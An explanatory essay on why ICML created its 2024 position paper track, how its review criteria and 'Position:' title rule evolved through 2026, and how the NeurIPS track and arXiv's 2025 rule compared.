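# The ICML 2024 position paper track: why it was created and how it worked

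## Why ICML invited position papers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is an annual academic conference on the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer programs learn from data. The non-profit International Machine Learning Society coordinates it. Researchers submit papers for review by other researchers, then present the accepted papers at the meeting and publish them in the conference's proceedings. ICML first invited position papers for its July 2024 meeting in Vienna. A position paper uses reasoning and evidence to argue for a view about what should be done. ICML gave these papers their own track, a separate stream of submissions with its own call and review criteria.

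The organisers distinguished the two kinds of paper most clearly in ICML's 2025 call for position papers, where they wrote that position papers argue for what should be done, while research papers report advances already made. So a paper that introduces a faster way to train a model is a research paper, and one that urges researchers to stop ranking models by training speed is a position paper, even if it contains no measurements of its own.

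Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that machine learning researchers strongly prefer conferences to journals, which matter most in much of science, because conferences review and publish faster and bring a paper more visibility. ICML is one of the big conferences, and it counted 9,095 attendees, in person and online, for the Vienna meeting. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, a report on trials that ran alongside a conference with 4,990 submissions, starts from the premise that publications in top venues often significantly affect a researcher's career. What ICML will accept therefore influences what researchers write. A doctoral student who spends two months on an argument that no leading conference will consider has two months less for work that one might publish.

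### What the main track left out

ICML required every paper accepted to its 2024 main track, the track for original research, to "contain novel results", whether theoretical or empirical. Reviewers were to weigh how objectively the authors had established those results and what scientific or technological impact they might have. A paper arguing that nobody should train models on copyrighted books without permission has no such result, so a reviewer who followed the criteria to the letter would have had to reject it, however good the argument.

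Four program chairs, Zico Kolter, Katherine Heller, Adrian Weller and Nuria Oliver, ran the selection of papers that year and set its rules. In late 2023, they explained why they were creating the new track in a blog post, *ICML 2024*, which the IEEE Information Theory Society reposted. As machine learning had grown, they wrote, many of its most important discussions were "happening outside of traditional technical papers". They wanted to encourage discussion of those topics and "respectful exchanges of views", so the track would take papers that advocate a viewpoint or try to bring more attention to a perspective. Reviewers would handle these papers within the normal process, under clear criteria.

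The chairs gave almost no other reason for the track. They did not say which discussions they had in mind or where these were taking place, and they offered no evidence that the discussions suffered from being elsewhere. The same post announced several other new features, including an ethics review committee and open nominations for reviewers. Still, the chairs did not intend the track to be a minor one, and ICML told authors to expect acceptance rates similar to those of the main track.

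ICML had occasionally published position papers before 2024. Kiri Wagstaff, who chaired the 2024 position paper track, had published one there twelve years earlier, while at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) called it a "short position paper" and said it contained no algorithms, theorems, experiments or results. She argued that much machine learning research had lost touch with problems that matter to people outside the field. Of the 152 ICML 2011 papers she reviewed, 148 reported experiments, but only one interpreted its results in the context of the domain its data came from. She then proposed six challenges for the field, such as saving $100 million through better decisions made with a machine learning system. She wrote that the paper would achieve its goal if it inspired thought and discussion, whether or not readers agreed with it.

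The same paper describes the obstacle. To publish at ICML, an author had to show a "machine learning contribution", which, by Wagstaff's account, reviewers often took to mean a new algorithm or a novel theoretical analysis. Her own paper still passed three anonymous reviewers, and it may have got in as an exception. In *ICML Posters and Scope*, a blog post from years before the track existed, one of the conference's program chairs listed the usual kinds of submission (applications, new algorithms, empirical comparisons, theory) and added "the exception" for papers that fitted none of them. Accepting one of these was a judgement call on whether it significantly furthered research into machine learning. An author with an argument to make therefore depended on reviewers and chairs who were willing to make an exception. *Machine Learning that Matters* would have failed outright under the wording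 of the 2024 main call, but the new track gave papers of its kind a regular route to publication.

### Discussion, exposure and "agenda-setting"

*An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) later credited the track with a larger purpose. It states that ICML's track and the later one at NeurIPS, the other leading machine learning conference, "were created for agenda-setting work". By this it means work that opens a new direction of research, as distinct from papers that propose repairs to an existing practice, such as a flawed benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). It also quotes what it calls the track's charter, according to which position papers should "shape future scholarly dialogue". That phrase does not appear in the program chairs' announcement, Wagstaff's notices publicising the 2024 call, or the ICML and NeurIPS calls for 2025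 and 2026.

The organisers' own writing from 2023 and 2024 supports a weaker claim. In December 2023, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) gave the goal as highlighting papers that stimulate productive and civil discussion on timely topics. Reviewers would ask, above all, whether a paper presented a compelling perspective that "warrants greater exposure" among machine learning researchers. Research priorities were one of ten suggested topics. In January, Wagstaff added examples of what would count as a position, starting with an argument for or against a research priority, followed by a call to action. But the list also included a statement of concern about ICML's own procedures and a recommendation for changing how researchers conduct and evaluate research. Such a recommendation is close to the repair work that Yang and colleagues distinguish from agenda-setting.

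The organisers plainly welcomed agenda-setting papers in 2024, but none of their statements from that first year gave such papers as the reason for the track. Discussion can change a community's priorities and so set its agenda, but that is a possible effect of the track, not its stated purpose. The purpose matters when judging the track, because a year of papers criticising benchmarks would be a disappointment if the aim was to open new directions, but may have served the aim well if it was discussion.

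The view that the track was meant to set the field's agenda fits NeurIPS a little better than ICML. NeurIPS opened its own track in 2025, which Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, presented as following ICML's. NeurIPS borrowed much of the language of ICML's call, but also asked authors which open problems the field should focus on more and which less, a question ICML had not asked. The stated goal was still discussion, and in the 2026 call the NeurIPS organisers asked for a contribution to a debate.

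### Hertzmann's case for position papers

The program chairs' two or three sentences left out most of the argument for the track. Aaron Hertzmann, a researcher in computer graphics and computer vision, had published a fuller argument in June 2023, some months before the announcement. His blog post, *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers*, called for peer-reviewed position paper tracks across computer science. Hertzmann (2023) first observed that researchers have plenty of opinions about where their field is going wrong but almost nowhere to record them. In his account, the serious conversations take place at dinners, in workshop talks, or at invitation-only meetings in "sunny European resorts", so only the people present hear them, and hardly anyone writes them down.

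Hertzmann's example was labels, the human annotations from which many vision systems learn, such as a note that a picture shows a dog. He had listened to years of debate about whether computer vision needs labels and whether anyone can define them properly. He wrote that someone who knew only the published literature might think everyone in the field found labels necessary and uncomplicated. He also worried about historians. Outside critics had started to infer what computer scientists believed from the models they built. He thought the critics had invented much of it, but there was no public writing to correct them with.

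Hertzmann wanted a forum that published its contributions, ran alongside the main conference and held authors to scholarly standards, but he knew of none that did all three. Social media suits quick reactions, but it often turns nasty and many researchers ignore it. *Communications of the ACM*, a general magazine for computer scientists, publishes essays of this sort, but not the debates internal to one field.

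Hertzmann was blogging himself, and thought it was a good way to get out a first version of an idea. But he argued that writing a paper forces the author to polish the idea and cite related work. It also brings the author citations and a publication to list on a CV or show a tenure committee. Position papers can help other researchers too. Hertzmann recalled that when reviewers insisted one of his papers needed a user study, he cited several position papers that argued otherwise. At a computer vision conference that summer, the researcher Sara Beery had pointed out that NeurIPS created an incentive for work on datasets by giving papers about them their own track. Hertzmann proposed doing the same for position papers.

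Like Hertzmann, ICML's announcement starts from important discussions that take place outside published papers. This similarity is not evidence that he influenced ICML, since neither the program chairs' post nor Wagstaff's notices mention him, and he was writing about graphics and vision venues. The idea also appeared elsewhere in computer science. SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval (the study of search), also had a track for perspectives papers in 2024, and its *Call For Perspectives Papers* did not require authors to beat the best existing system in an experiment.

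Hertzmann wanted single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper, to be the default, but ICML kept double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's identity. Hertzmann's reason was that an author's identity and experience may be part of the case. For example, a complaint about reviewing means something different from a person who has spent twenty years organising it. Double-blind review prevents a well-known author's name from giving their argument an advantage over a newcomer's, but it also removes testimony that Hertzmann thought reviewers should weigh.

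### Can peer review judge an opinion?

The main doubt about inviting position papers is that peer review may be the wrong way to judge them. Yang and colleagues point out that if an author claims a benchmark rewards the wrong thing, a reviewer can examine the experiment or rerun it. But if the author claims that the field should give priority to some new problem, the reviewer has to guess at the long-run course of research, and that guess is subjective and hard to defend in a written review. Overworked reviewers will tend to favour claims that are easier to check, and authors will learn to supply them. Engelhardt and Gorman, who have run such a track, conceded part of this point in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*. They admitted that their criteria were "more subjective than the community is used to" and said they were considering a public appeals process.

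Hertzmann had already given reasons to peer-review opinions. He first argued that a position paper should ground its opinions in fact, with rigorous citation, and he ruled out angry rants and science fiction. He added that several reviewers give an author deeper feedback than a single editor who votes a piece up or down, and that peer review is a sign to both authors and conference attendees that the papers should be taken seriously.

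This only partly answers the doubt. Reviewers can check whether the cited facts are right, whether the author has dealt with the obvious objection and whether the conclusion follows. But a paper can pass all of those tests and still be about something that doesn't matter, and reviewers have little more than their own judgement to decide whether it does. Hertzmann's other two reasons concern the benefits of review, not its accuracy. ICML responded in 2024 by telling reviewers that they need not agree with a position. This separates the quality of an argument from the appeal of its conclusion, but reviewers must still decide how important the topic is. The organisers have since tightened the standard. In ICML's 2026 call, they required a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable" against credible alternatives, and they discouraged papers that promote unsupported opinion. NeurIPS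 moved in the same direction that year, giving more weight to how well an author argues and less to how much discussion might follow, and its organisers acknowledged that standards for such papers were "still forming".

### arXiv's rule of October 2025

In October 2025, two years after the program chairs' announcement, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider position papers and review articles, which survey existing work, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv is a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and many people in machine learning read new work there first. The decision gave position paper tracks a value that nobody had claimed for them in 2023, because they could provide the required peer review and acceptance.

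arXiv made the change because of the volume of submissions, and described it as stricter enforcement of existing rules more than a new policy. It told 404 Media, a technology news site, that large language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results. It complained mainly about review articles, which were arriving by the hundreds every month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv gave no comparable count for position papers, so it is hard to tell how much they had added to the volume and how much they were simply included along with review articles.

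In 2024 ICML allowed authors to post a paper on a preprint server while it was under review, so they could share an argument with the field before the conference decided on it. Under the new rule, a position paper must be accepted before it can go on arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository reminded Stanford's computer scientists that it would still take their unreviewed position papers and give them a permanent identifier, and anyone can put a PDF on a personal website, but neither has arXiv's readership.

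The leading conferences accept few position papers. ICML published 73 in 2025. *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 submissions that reached full consideration, about 8%. Authors rejected by both conferences can no longer post their paper on arXiv instead, and have to find another journal or conference that reviews position papers.

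## What authors had to submit, and the "Position:" title

Authors learned the rules of the new track in stages. Kolter and colleagues announced it before 13 November 2023 but gave almost no detail. On 20 December, Wagstaff sent the track's goal and a list of topics to a machine learning mailing list. She announced six review criteria on 10 January 2024, the day after submissions opened, and sent a reminder on 28 January. The deadline was 1 February, the same as for the main track, and ICML ruled out extensions. This gave authors six weeks from the December notice and three weeks from the announcement of the criteria.

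The ten suggested topics included the strengths and limits of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), open versus closed models in research, and the shift to foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Others were privacy, the legality of using copyrighted training data, and the spread of misinformation. Authors could also assess trends in machine learning scholarship, argue about research priorities, or suggest how the field could do more good.

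The remaining topic was the concerns of "the AI ethics community or the AI/AGI safety community". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. People in AI ethics mostly study harms such as discrimination, while many in AI safety worry about powerful systems that humans cannot control. In 2024 much of the safety argument was about systems that did not exist yet, so researchers could seldom test it directly, which made it a poor fit for a main track that required novel results. Wagstaff told authors that the topics were only suggestions and that they could address any aspect of machine learning.

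ICML's general instructions for authors had no separate rules for position papers. ICML allowed eight pages for the main text, plus unlimited references and appendices, and automatically rejected papers whose main text was longer. Review was double-blind, so authors had to refer to their own earlier work in the third person.

### The six criteria of January 2024

The first criterion was that a paper clearly state a position on a machine learning topic, such as that conferences should make researchers report how much electricity they used to train a model. The second, support, required reasons and, where appropriate, evidence, for instance that researchers who have to report their consumption go on to reduce it. Significance meant showing that the topic matters, perhaps with figures on how much electricity the field uses. For discussion potential, reviewers asked whether the topic was likely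 to start a constructive and useful discussion at ICML, even if they disagreed with the author. The last two criteria were communication quality, meaning clear writing and organisation, and context, meaning that the paper discussed and cited the relevant literature and events, such as earlier proposals for energy reporting.

Wagstaff added to the first criterion that papers describing new research without advocating a position belonged in the main track. A paper that only measured the electricity use of fifty models, for example, would have belonged there. Position papers could still include results, as long as the results supported an argument. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) includes several experiments, and ICML published it as a position paper.

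None of the six criteria required the position to be new, although the reviewers' scoring scale favoured issues that people had not yet discussed widely. The criteria also did not require authors to present the best case against their position. The context criterion came closest to requiring this, but an author could meet it by citing mostly people who agreed.

### What the prefix is for

The title of every position paper in the 2024 proceedings starts with "Position:", which was supposed to make these papers recognisable. They have no separate section in PMLR's *Volume 235* (2024), which lists all the conference's papers by first author's surname. The position paper by Altmeyer and colleagues therefore comes between a paper on detecting prediction errors in regression models and one on a hyperbolic optimizer.

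Without the "Position:" prefix, readers would often have to guess whether a paper was a position paper. The same volume contains "Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes" and "Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance". Both titles sound like positions, but neither has the prefix, so readers can infer that these are main-track papers. Readers can also tell from the prefix that the authors are arguing for a view and that the reviewers who accepted the paper did not have to share that view.

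The prefix is part of the official title, so it also appears in any citation that copies that title. This makes it a little harder to cite an argument as if it were an established finding. However, authors can leave the prefix off the versions they post elsewhere.

### When ICML introduced it

It is unclear when in the 2024 cycle ICML began to require the prefix. Wagstaff did not mention it in her notices, but she linked to a fuller call on ICML's website that may have. The rule is not in the general author instructions or the reviewer instructions. In the main call, ICML told authors not to change their titles after the submission deadline and warned that it might delete without review any papers that broke this rule.

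Yet some titles did change between preprint and publication. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) posted "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" on 5 March, and ICML published it under the same title with "Position:" in front. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) posted "Social Choice for AI Alignment: Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" on 16 April. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. The published title, "Position: Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback", adds the prefix and turns a topic into a recommendation. Altmeyer and colleagues changed their title even more. They posted "Position Paper: Against Spurious Sparks—Dovelating Inflated AI Claims" on 7 February and kept only the words "Position" and "Claims" in the published title.

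ICML most likely asked for the new titles after it had accepted the papers. It scheduled decisions for 1 May and set a 29 May deadline for final versions. In between, authors could improve an accepted paper as long as its content stayed essentially the same. The ban on new titles would not necessarily have prevented this, because its penalty was deletion without review, which could no longer apply to an accepted paper.

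But this is an inference, and the date of the rule remains unknown. Preprints are weak evidence of what authors submitted. ICML forbade authors to publicly identify their work as an ICML submission during review, so some may have used the prefix in the submission and dropped it from the preprint. One preprint from six days after the deadline is labeled "Position Paper", which could reflect an early ICML instruction with slightly different wording or just the authors' choice.

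### Titles that state the position

ICML made the title rule explicit in its 2025 call, which Wagstaff and her new co-chair, Jerry Zhu, announced on 7 December 2024. The full version required a title to start with "Position:" and to state the position. In ICML's examples, which used an invented field, "Position: Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" was acceptable, but "Position: Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning" was not.

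A simple way to apply the rule is to ask whether someone could disagree with the title alone. "Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance", one of the 2024 papers, passes because its title makes a claim. Governance here means the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use AI. A reader could reply that lawyers and civil servants can manage without more technical help, though few people would say so.

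Mila (2024), an AI research institute in Quebec, listed "Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" among its ICML papers. This title does not satisfy the rule, because a reader cannot tell from it whether the authors think that open models (those whose developers let anyone download them) do more good than harm. Either "Position: Developers Should Release Foundation Models Openly" or "Position: Developers Should Stop Releasing Foundation Models Openly" would satisfy it. "Position: Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning", by Rolnick et al. (2024), fails in the same way, even though the abstract contains a clear complaint about how the field reviews, hires and teaches. The safe harbor title is a borderline case, because a reader can guess that the authors want a safe harbor but not who should provide it.

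These papers broke no known rule, since ICML published them before it issued the 2025 call. If the organisers already wanted titles to state positions in 2024, they apparently did not insist on it. Conitzer's and Altmeyer's teams each chose a new title that would have met the 2025 requirement, so the organisers may have encouraged such titles before they required them.

The prefix is still an ICML convention and appears in the titles of its *2026 position papers*. NeurIPS asked in 2026 for titles that state the position, but its examples did not include the prefix.

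### What ICML added in 2025

The title was one of several places where authors now had to state their thesis. ICML also required them to identify the paper as a position paper and summarise the position in the abstract, then state it again in bold in the introduction. The organisers did not explain why, but it was probably because some authors in 2024 had left their position vague or had none. The first question on the reviewing form had already been whether the paper stated a position at all. A bold sentence on the first page lets a reviewer answer that quickly, and an author who cannot write one finds out before submitting that the paper belongs elsewhere.

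The Alternative Views section was more demanding. In it, authors had to describe and address at least one viable position opposed to their own. ICML ruled out strawmen (weak versions of a view that are easy to refute) and made the section a seventh review criterion. The author who wants conferences to require electricity figures would have to address the objection that measurements from different data centres are not comparable, or that the extra work would fall hardest on small university groups.

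The written section on opposing views addresses a gap in the 2024 criteria, under which a paper could be well supported and well cited but still one-sided. At the 2024 conference, ICML had already told authors giving talks on position papers to spend two minutes on an opposing view. The written section probably grew out of this, though ICML did not say so. Putting the opposing view in the paper lets reviewers judge it before they decide.

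On 28 January 2025, two days before the deadline, ICML clarified that the section had to be in the main body. In an appendix, it would not have counted toward the eight-page limit, and reviewers could have ignored it. Authors still choose which opponents to answer, and only a reviewer who knows the debate will notice if they leave out the strongest.

ICML also replaced six of the ten suggested topics. It dropped research priorities and the line about the AI ethics and AGI safety communities, and added regulation, research ethics and what the next generation of researchers needs to know. It told authors that "controversial topics are welcome." The old topics were still allowed. The first example of a position was still an argument for or against a research direction, but ICML now specified that this did not mean a particular algorithm or solution.

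### What ICML added in 2026

A paper can state a thesis and answer an objection even when the thesis isn't worth arguing for. For example, "Researchers should take safety seriously" fits in a title and an abstract, and one can invent an opponent for it, but hardly anyone would learn anything from the paper. The 2026 requirement that a position be non-obvious, falsifiable (some possible evidence could show it to be wrong) and defendable is probably a response to such papers.

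That standard is awkward for position papers because no experiment can refute a recommendation itself, and ICML did not explain how reviewers should apply it. The sensible reading is that the facts behind the recommendation must be open to refutation. For example, if an author argues that conferences should pay reviewers because paid reviewers write better reviews, a trial could show that they do not. The governance title that passes the 2025 rule might have had more trouble with "non-obvious", since a reviewer could object that hardly anyone believes AI governance needs no technical expertise.

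In 2026, ICML also reworded two criteria it had used in 2024 and 2025, so that the position, rather than the topic, had to be important and likely to inspire discussion. Under the earlier wording, a dull position on copyright could score well because copyright is an important topic.

The organisers also discouraged technical papers with only "a minor persuasive element" and gave "everyone should use my new and better learning algorithm" as an example of something that is not a real position. Otherwise, authors could have turned almost any main-track paper into a position paper by adding a recommendation to use its method.

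The eighth criterion, new in 2026, was a call to action. ICML encouraged authors to include a section on it, so that readers would know by the end "what steps should be taken by whom". The criterion was probably aimed at papers that diagnose a problem and then appeal to "the community" without saying who should act. Some earlier papers had already been more specific. In 2024, for example, Longpre and colleagues called on major AI developers to make two specified commitments.

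ICML relaxed some rules. In 2025, papers had to state their position in the abstract and in bold in the introduction, but ICML then moved both requirements to a list of "helpful tips". The title rule and the Alternative Views section stayed compulsory. ICML also exempted position papers from the plain-language summary it had introduced in 2025, reasoning that the public should be able to understand the paper itself.

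## How reviewers judged arguments beside technical papers

In 2024, position papers followed the same calendar as technical papers. Authors submitted by 1 February. From 2 to 7 February, reviewers and area chairs (senior reviewers who each oversee a group of papers) bid on submissions by marking those they would like to handle. Bidding helps match papers with people who know the subject, but the people keenest to review a position paper may be those who already support or oppose its argument.

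Reviewers had four weeks, from 16 February to 14 March, and ICML aimed for three reviews of every paper. Review was double-blind, although a reviewer could sometimes work out who the authors were from a preprint. ICML did not count this as a breach of the rules, but it asked reviewers not to try to identify authors.

From 21 to 28 March, authors could read their reviews and write a rebuttal, but they could not upload a revised paper. Reviewers then saw the rebuttals and discussed them with the authors until 4 April. Reviewers and area chairs conferred until 11 April, and area chairs had until 16 April to write meta-reviews, which weigh up the reviews and recommend a decision. ICML planned to notify authors on 2 May, thirteen weeks after the submission deadline.

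Kolter and colleagues had promised that position papers would go through the normal process, and ICML put the instructions for both tracks on one page. But it didn't say there or in the announcement whether the same reviewers and area chairs handled both tracks. By 2026, ICML told main-track area chairs to report problems with their assignments to a senior area chair, and position-track area chairs to go directly to that track's chairs. Those instructions don't settle whether the tracks shared reviewers and area chairs in 2024.

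It would be useful to know how reviewers judged position papers alongside technical ones, because the two call for different expertise. A reviewer who mostly checks proofs may be a poor judge of an argument about copyright law, and a specialist in AI policy may struggle with a claim about Bayesian statistics.

### The two review forms

Whoever the reviewers were, ICML gave them a different form for each track.

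| | Main track | Position paper track |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | None on position | Does the paper clearly state a position? |
| Scores from 1 to 4 | Soundness, presentation, contribution | Support, significance, discussion, presentation, context |
| Overall rating of 10 | Technically flawless, with groundbreaking impact on AI | Outstanding argument on an urgent issue that affects society beyond ICML |
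| Overall rating of 7 | Technically solid, with high impact on at least one sub-area | Solid argument on an issue that has received attention but remains unresolved |
| Overall rating of 3 | Technical flaws, weak evaluation or inadequate reproducibility | Weakly stated position, flawed logic, inadequate support or an issue of limited scope |
| Overall rating of 1 | Trivial results or unaddressed ethical problems | No position |

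Main-track reviewers scored soundness, which covered technical claims, research methods and evidence. The nearest equivalent for position papers was support, which required clear reasoning, with evidence "where appropriate", so a paper could earn a high score with reasoning alone. Position papers also received a separate score for context, which covered the treatment of earlier work that main-track reviewers judged as part of presentation. A separate score makes sense for position papers because an author who ignores the earlier debate may repeat an argument that somebody has already answered.

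Main-track reviewers also had to assess whether authors had adequately addressed the limitations of their work, and ICML told them to reward candour. The review form for position papers did not include this question, although someone arguing for a view has at least as much reason to leave out inconvenient facts. Reviewers could still criticise such omissions, unprompted, when assessing a paper's support for its position.

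The overall rating depended partly on the choice of issue. An 8 required a strong argument about an important issue that had not yet been widely discussed and that mattered to at least one part of the ICML community. For a 9, the issue had to affect the whole community. Read literally, these descriptions ruled out an 8 or a 9 for even an excellent paper on a familiar controversy. The same paper could still earn a 10 if the issue was timely and urgent, because the description of that rating did not repeat the condition about earlier discussion.

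Reviewers probably treated the descriptions as rough guides, but a single number had to cover both the quality of an argument and the importance of its subject. A 6, for example, could come from a solid argument about a moderately important issue or a brilliant argument about a minor one. An area chair would have needed the separate scores and written comments to tell which.

A rating of 1, the lowest possible, also had a different meaning in each track. On the main form it meant that the paper was very poor, but on the position form it meant that the authors had not advocated a position and might have picked the wrong track. A paper reporting an excellent experiment could therefore receive a 1 in the position track. The reviewer instructions included no procedure for moving such a paper to the main track.

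### Reviewing without agreeing

ICML told position paper reviewers to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses but not to comment on whether they agreed with its position. Suppose a paper argues that conferences should stop accepting research on facial recognition. A reviewer who builds such systems could object that the authors ignored the technology's use in finding missing children, which is a gap in their support for the position, but not that the ban is a bad idea. The authors can answer the first objection in a rebuttal, and an area chair can judge whether they have done so, but a bare statement of disagreement gives them no specific criticism to answer or evaluate.

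The rule is sensible, but reviewers can easily get around it, even unintentionally. A reviewer who dislikes a conclusion will probably search harder for flaws in the argument and may give it a lower score for support without mentioning the disagreement. The area chair then can't tell whether the score came from someone who disagreed with the paper. ICML could have asked reviewers to disclose their view in a note that only the area chair could read.

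The rule is hardest to follow for positions about values, which ICML explicitly allowed. If an author argues that protecting people's privacy is worth a loss of accuracy, evidence can show how much accuracy a method loses, but not whether that loss is worth it. For a reviewer, judging whether the author's reasons are good is then close to deciding whether to agree.

ICML published the reviews and meta-reviews of accepted papers after the decisions, which gave reviewers some reason to judge papers fairly. It published those of rejected papers only if the authors opted in, so if reviewers did get a paper rejected because they disliked its conclusion, outsiders may never see the evidence.

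### One abstract on both forms

The safe harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues illustrates how much it could matter whether a work was written as a position paper or a technical paper. This example is based on the paper's abstract, not on the reviews it received.

The paper is about outsiders who test AI systems for dangers, including by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. AI companies' terms of service are meant to deter misuse, but they also discourage this testing, and some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues want major developers to commit to a safe harbor, a promise not to punish safety research done in the public interest. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these too poorly funded, too unrepresentative and too dependent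 on the companies' own incentives.

A main-track reviewer would have trouble rating this abstract. It has no experiment or technical method to check for soundness, though the reviewer could ask for evidence that researchers are afraid. On contribution, the question is clearly important, but ICML also asked whether the results were valuable to share, and the abstract contains a proposal instead of results. The reviewer would also have little basis for giving an overall rating of 4 or higher, because the description of each of those ratings begins by calling the paper technically solid, strong or flawless.

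On the position form, the reviewer could answer yes to the opening question and then assess the support for three claims: that the terms of service discourage research, that the access programmes don't fill the gap, and that a safe harbor would not make misuse worse. The wording of the terms and researchers' experiences could support the first two. The third is a prediction, and the obvious worry is that an attacker could pose as a researcher. ICML asked reviewers to use the questions field for points where an author's answer might change their opinion, so it would be a good place to ask how a company could tell attackers from researchers.

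Longpre and colleagues also write that their proposals came from their "collective experience" of safety, privacy and trustworthiness research. The reviewer could not check whether they had that experience, because the review was double-blind. Hertzmann had wanted reviewers to know authors' names for similar reasons.

The reviewer would judge significance by how serious the untested risks might be, and discussion by whether ICML's attendees would have something useful to contribute. They would judge context by whether the paper cited related arrangements, such as the protection some software companies offer to people who report security flaws. If the reviewer found the argument strong, the choice between an 8, a 9 and a 10 would depend largely on how many people the issue affected.

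Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns. Both forms had a box for legal compliance problems, including breaches of terms of service, though a paper that discusses such breaches has not necessarily committed any. Area chairs sorted the flagged papers and sent the difficult ones to specialists. If nobody could fix the problem, the program chairs decided the case.

### NeurIPS tries a different process

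In 2025, Engelhardt and Gorman chaired the first position paper track at NeurIPS. They credited ICML's 2024 track as their inspiration but wanted theirs to be distinct. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) confirms that each track had its own chairs, program committee and process that year, so Engelhardt and Gorman were free to experiment.

Engelhardt and Gorman received 657 submissions and desk-rejected 140 (21%), turning them down without full review. The organisers screened every paper by hand and checked each rejection a second time. They rejected papers with bad formatting, arguments they had trouble following, or titles that did not reflect the argument. They also rejected many papers that urged the community to adopt the authors' own technical method and offered benchmark results as evidence. The chairs apologised for giving authors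 only a few words of explanation, then wrote to authors individually and reversed a few rejections.

ICML's 2024 review form did not address these half-technical papers. An author who tells everyone to use a new algorithm is advocating something, so a reviewer could reasonably have answered yes to the form's opening question. ICML did not explicitly discourage such papers until 2026.

The most contentious change at NeurIPS was replacing rebuttals with a survey. According to NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), authors were to receive the survey in the week of 10 August, while reviewers and area chairs were already conferring. Authors could explain how they would revise their papers, and NeurIPS assured them that the decision-makers had read their answers. They could also request adjudication if they suspected reviewer misconduct, but the organisers did not intend this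 as a way to change scores.

The organisers had little time and hoped for more civil exchanges. They also cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to "peer review bullying". Authors were frustrated that they could not discuss possible changes with their reviewers. NeurIPS restored discussion between authors and reviewers for 2026, though it reported that adjudication had uncovered some misconduct despite being "noisy".

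ICML avoided this problem in 2024 by keeping both the rebuttal and a week of discussion. That was the better choice for position papers, because a reviewer who misunderstands the thesis will also misjudge the support for it, and the author is the person most likely to notice. ICML did less about bullying. In its rebuttal instructions, it advised authors that professional and polite language usually works best, but it gave reviewers no special protection beyond anonymity and the ordinary code of conduct.

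### Missing reviewers and 40 accepted papers

About 35% of the reviewers on the 2025 NeurIPS track were unresponsive. The organisers had to find emergency reviewers so that every paper would get at least three reviews, and they missed their notification date of 18 September. When they saw the delay coming, they advised authors to prepare their papers for other conferences without waiting for a decision. Some still missed the deadlines for resubmitting elsewhere. The organisers blamed the unfamiliar format, uncertainty about what reviewers should do, and having recruited too few people to cover for those who dropped out.

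ICML's shared timetable would not have prevented this on its own, since the NeurIPS position track had also started with the same deadlines as the other tracks. ICML did give reviewers a detailed form, which may have reduced the uncertainty, but its 2024 reviewer instructions included no penalty for failing to deliver a review. NeurIPS introduced one for its position track in 2026, as part of a scheme covering all its tracks. Reviewers who are late reviewing a position paper can now expect the organisers to withhold the reviews of their own submissions, including those to the main track.

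The NeurIPS organisers accepted only 40 papers so that they could give each author more attention, including new presentation formats and advice on communicating the message. They acknowledged turning down papers with high scores. Authors complained that the track was exclusive and had room for too few viewpoints, and the organisers recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept more papers. ICML had avoided this complaint by planning for acceptance rates similar to those of its main track.

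Many people also thought that NeurIPS had been biased against technical topics. The organisers partly agreed. They had passed over some excellent papers because the subject required specialised knowledge that might limit discussion, and they later admitted that their reviewers' expertise may have been skewed towards certain areas. In 2026 they began recruiting reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks, which also keeps a reviewer from getting a full load of papers from each of two tracks. If ICML drew on its main-track reviewers in 2024, it already had much of this protection.

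In 2026, NeurIPS also asked authors to explain why their paper suited the position track rather than another, to keep the tracks distinct. The organisers planned to use the explanations to check individual papers and to refine the criteria for later years.

### AI-written arguments in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write their position papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. It desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) under this policy. It asked for evidence of compliance for another 123 and planned to reject any whose authors could not provide it by 15 June.

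The organisers argued that AI-generated prose can read smoothly while departing from what its authors meant, leaving reviewers to check it. Such prose also makes it hard to know who deserves credit for the ideas. They allowed AI in the research behind a paper, but thought that having it write the final argument brought too little benefit to justify the burden on reviewers.

The organisers used Pangram, a commercial detector, to find such papers. It divides a text into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated writing. Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers when it used its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, compared with 2.1% of a sample of papers from the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets. Because a long passage might contain only a little AI text, the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of position papers with at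 least 90% of their passages flagged then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

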